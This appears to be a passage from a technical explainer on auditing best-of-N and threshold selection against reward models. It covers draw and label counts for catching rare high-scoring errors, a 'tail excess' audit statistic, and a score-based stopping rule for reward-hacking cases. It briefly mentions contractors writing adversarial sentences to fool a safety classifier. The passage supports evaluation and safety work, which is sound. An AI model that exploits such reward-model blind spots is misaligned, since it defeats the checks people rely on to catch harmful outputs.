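An error has to turn up in a sample before anyone can label it. If an error has probability p, then n random draws miss it with probability (1−p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1−p), or about 3/p.

An error with a probability of one in a million therefore takes about three million draws to find.

If the error scores in the top thousandth of the three million candidates, labelling the 3,000 highest-scoring ones is enough to find it. The generator still has to write all three million, and the classifier still has to score them. Finding one error also gives a poor estimate of how common such errors are. With one error in three million draws, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about one in 120 million to one in 540,000.

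The most direct audit of tail risk is to run the selection rule exactly as it will operate and label each winner. If none of m winners is an error, the tail risk is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. Showing that the risk is below r therefore takes about 3/r labels and 3N/r draws.

| Tail risk to rule out | Labels | Draws, N = 10 | Draws, N = 100 | Draws, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
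| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 million | 300 million | 3 billion |

A cutoff at the top 1/N needs the same number of labels as best-of-N and, on average, the same number of draws. A cutoff with the same mean quantile as best-of-N needs about half as many draws.

A busy system can quickly make more draws than its audit covered. A service that answers 30,000 prompts a day with best-of-100 makes three million draws daily. An audit of three million draws has a 5% chance of missing a top-scoring error that occurs once per million draws on average. If the audit missed it, the service would return that error about three times a day.

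A deliberate search can find errors that random draws miss. Contractors found such errors in Redwood Research's classifier by writing sentences describing injuries to fool it. But this kind of search doesn't show how often the generator would produce text that causes those errors.

### Auditing best-of-N with a threshold

Finding more common failures takes far less data. Gui and colleagues propose a statistic called tail excess, the average quality of the top-scoring fraction minus the average quality of all candidates. In the earlier notation, this is T(alpha) − T(1), the gain from threshold conditioning over a single random draw.

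This threshold measurement can also be used to audit best-of-N, because best-of-N is threshold conditioning with the runner-up's score as the cutoff. Its average gain over a single draw is the tail excess averaged over these random cutoffs. If tail excess is negative at every likely cutoff for a given N, best-of-N is almost certainly worse than no selection.

Gui and colleagues tested the statistic on the PPE data. They split each task's prompts in half and, on one half, compared the average accuracy of the top four responses with that of all 32. If the top four did worse, they chose the N from 1 to 32 that gave the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they left N at 32. They measured the effect on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

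This gave 130 test cases from 65 pairings of a task and a reward model. In nine of these cases, the chosen cap produced a statistically clear gain on the unused half. The table shows how well three measurements from the first half predicted those nine. Average precision summarises how often a warning is right across all warning levels. Random guessing would score about 0.069.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval for AUC | Average precision |
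|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954–0.998 | 0.825 |
| Ranking accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927–0.995 | 0.747 |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133–0.589 | 0.057 |

Tail excess may have outperformed ranking accuracy by chance. Both measures use labels. The spread of the top scores can be computed without them, but it predicted no better than guessing. A wide spread can come from correct answers as easily as from incorrect ones, which is also the main objection to using the Hill estimate in Best-of-Tails.

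Capping N raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 pairings and 9.2 points across the six programming pairings with negative tail excess. A rank-based version of soft best-of-N, with its temperature tuned on the same labels, gained 0.68 points across all pairings and 9.2 points across those six. After correcting for the number of tests, the gains from capping were statistically significant in four of the six pairings. For three of those four, the best N was 1, so the audit led to dropping the scorer.

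As a check, the researchers included a deliberately poor scorer that scored responses by verbosity. It had negative tail excess on all five tasks, and capping N gave a clear gain on three.

The audit can still miss errors in a narrower band than the one it measures. In the invented story example, about 98.7% of the completions in the top eighth are harmless, compared with 90% overall, so tail excess is almost nine percentage points. An audit of the top eighth would therefore leave N uncapped, even though most of the completions in the top thousandth are harmful. An audit for best-of-1,000 has to measure roughly the top thousandth, which requires much larger pools.

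### A stopping rule that needs no labels

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a way to stop sampling before errors dominate, using only the scores. As the scores for a prompt arrive, the method fits a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to them. It treats the distribution with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect answers, then estimates the turning scale N* from the two means and standard deviations.

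The method stops sampling once it has made at least 32 draws, the lower-scoring group has the larger spread, and the number of draws has reached N*. It then returns the highest-scoring answer so far. If the fitted means are 2 apart and the standard deviations are 1 for the higher-scoring group and 1.6 for the lower, N* is e^(4/0.72), or about 259 draws. The method requires at least 32 draws because the formula for the highest Gaussian score is unreliable in small batches.

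The table shows accuracy with up to 8,192 draws. The hacking cases are those where the researchers found that accuracy rose and then fell.

| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, stopping | Hacking cases, no stopping | Hacking cases, stopping | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
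| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

The rule saved between a fifth and a third of the compute with almost no loss of overall accuracy. It was much less successful at preventing harm, recovering only 29–44% of the accuracy lost between N = 32 and N = 8,192 in the hacking cases. With Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B, for example, always stopping at 32 draws would have given 15.8% accuracy in those cases, twice the rule's 7.9%, but would have lowered accuracy over all cases from 37.3% to 32.6%. For the same average number of draws, the rule matched or beat five variants of an earlier stopping rule.

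The method should fail when incorrect answers have the higher mean, because it then confuses the two groups. If incorrect answers also have the larger spread, accuracy falls steadily as N grows, but the rule never stops sampling. If correct answers have the larger spread, accuracy would eventually recover, but the rule may stop before it does.

Incorrect answers had the higher mean in 11.1% of the cases examined. Stopping could prevent a recovery in only 1.4% of all cases, while the rule's conditions held as intended in 70.8%. Requiring the means to differ by at least 1 would reduce the last two figures to 0.4% and 57.2%. In the other cases where incorrect answers had the higher mean, nearly one in ten overall, accuracy falls steadily and the rule doesn't trigger, so this requirement doesn't help.

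Rare high-scoring errors are a harder problem. The scores contain no sign of one before it appears. If several appear far above the other scores, the fit may treat them as the correct answers because they form the group with the higher mean. Stopping wouldn't remove them, since the method still returns the top scorer. The rule is better suited to a broad difference in spread than to a small cluster of bad candidates at the top.

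### How far to trust an audit

Some would argue that audits make best-of-N and strict thresholds safe enough, because the failures found so far were easy to detect. In the MATH-500 test where Tulu scored answers without the questions, the exact best N was 3. An extra draw has the most weight at score quantile N/(N+1), which is the 75th percentile when N is 3, so quality probably began to fall near there. A few labelled answers per prompt would be enough to show this. With K labelled answers per prompt, an audit can also estimate the accuracy of best-of-N for every N up to K, without bias or extrapolation.

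The opposing view is that these experiments could hardly have found very rare errors. A PPE task has about 16,000 responses, so an error that occurs once in a million responses has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among them. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool, and say that leaving N at 32 after an audit does not certify larger budgets.

One can go further by assuming a shape for the tail. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above each level. A line that flattens at high scores suggests a heavy tail. But a plot of 1,000 incorrect answers contains almost no information beyond the top thousandth, so it can miss a rare heavy-tailed component. The plot can justify a cautious guess about a somewhat larger N, but not a guarantee.

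For ordinary mistakes, the case for relying on audits is strong. An operator can choose the N or cutoff with the highest accuracy on labelled prompts, confirm it on other prompts, and stay within the tested range. The operator needs a new audit after changing the generator or input format, since both changes affected the results in the experiments.

An audit that finds no errors can still miss rare and severe harms. If it splits M draws into separate batches of N and finds no errors among the winners, it supports a tail risk below r only when N is at most about r·M/3. For a threshold, the cutoff can be no stricter than the top 3/(r·M). With 30,000 draws and a tolerated risk of 1%, the limit is best-of-100 or a cutoff at the top 1%. With a tolerated risk of one in a million, 30,000 draws are too few to support that bound even for a single output with no selection. Selection can then multiply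 an unmeasured risk by up to N for best-of-N, or by up to 1/alpha for a threshold that keeps the top fraction alpha. This is a reason to keep N small or the cutoff loose even when every labelled test has gone well.
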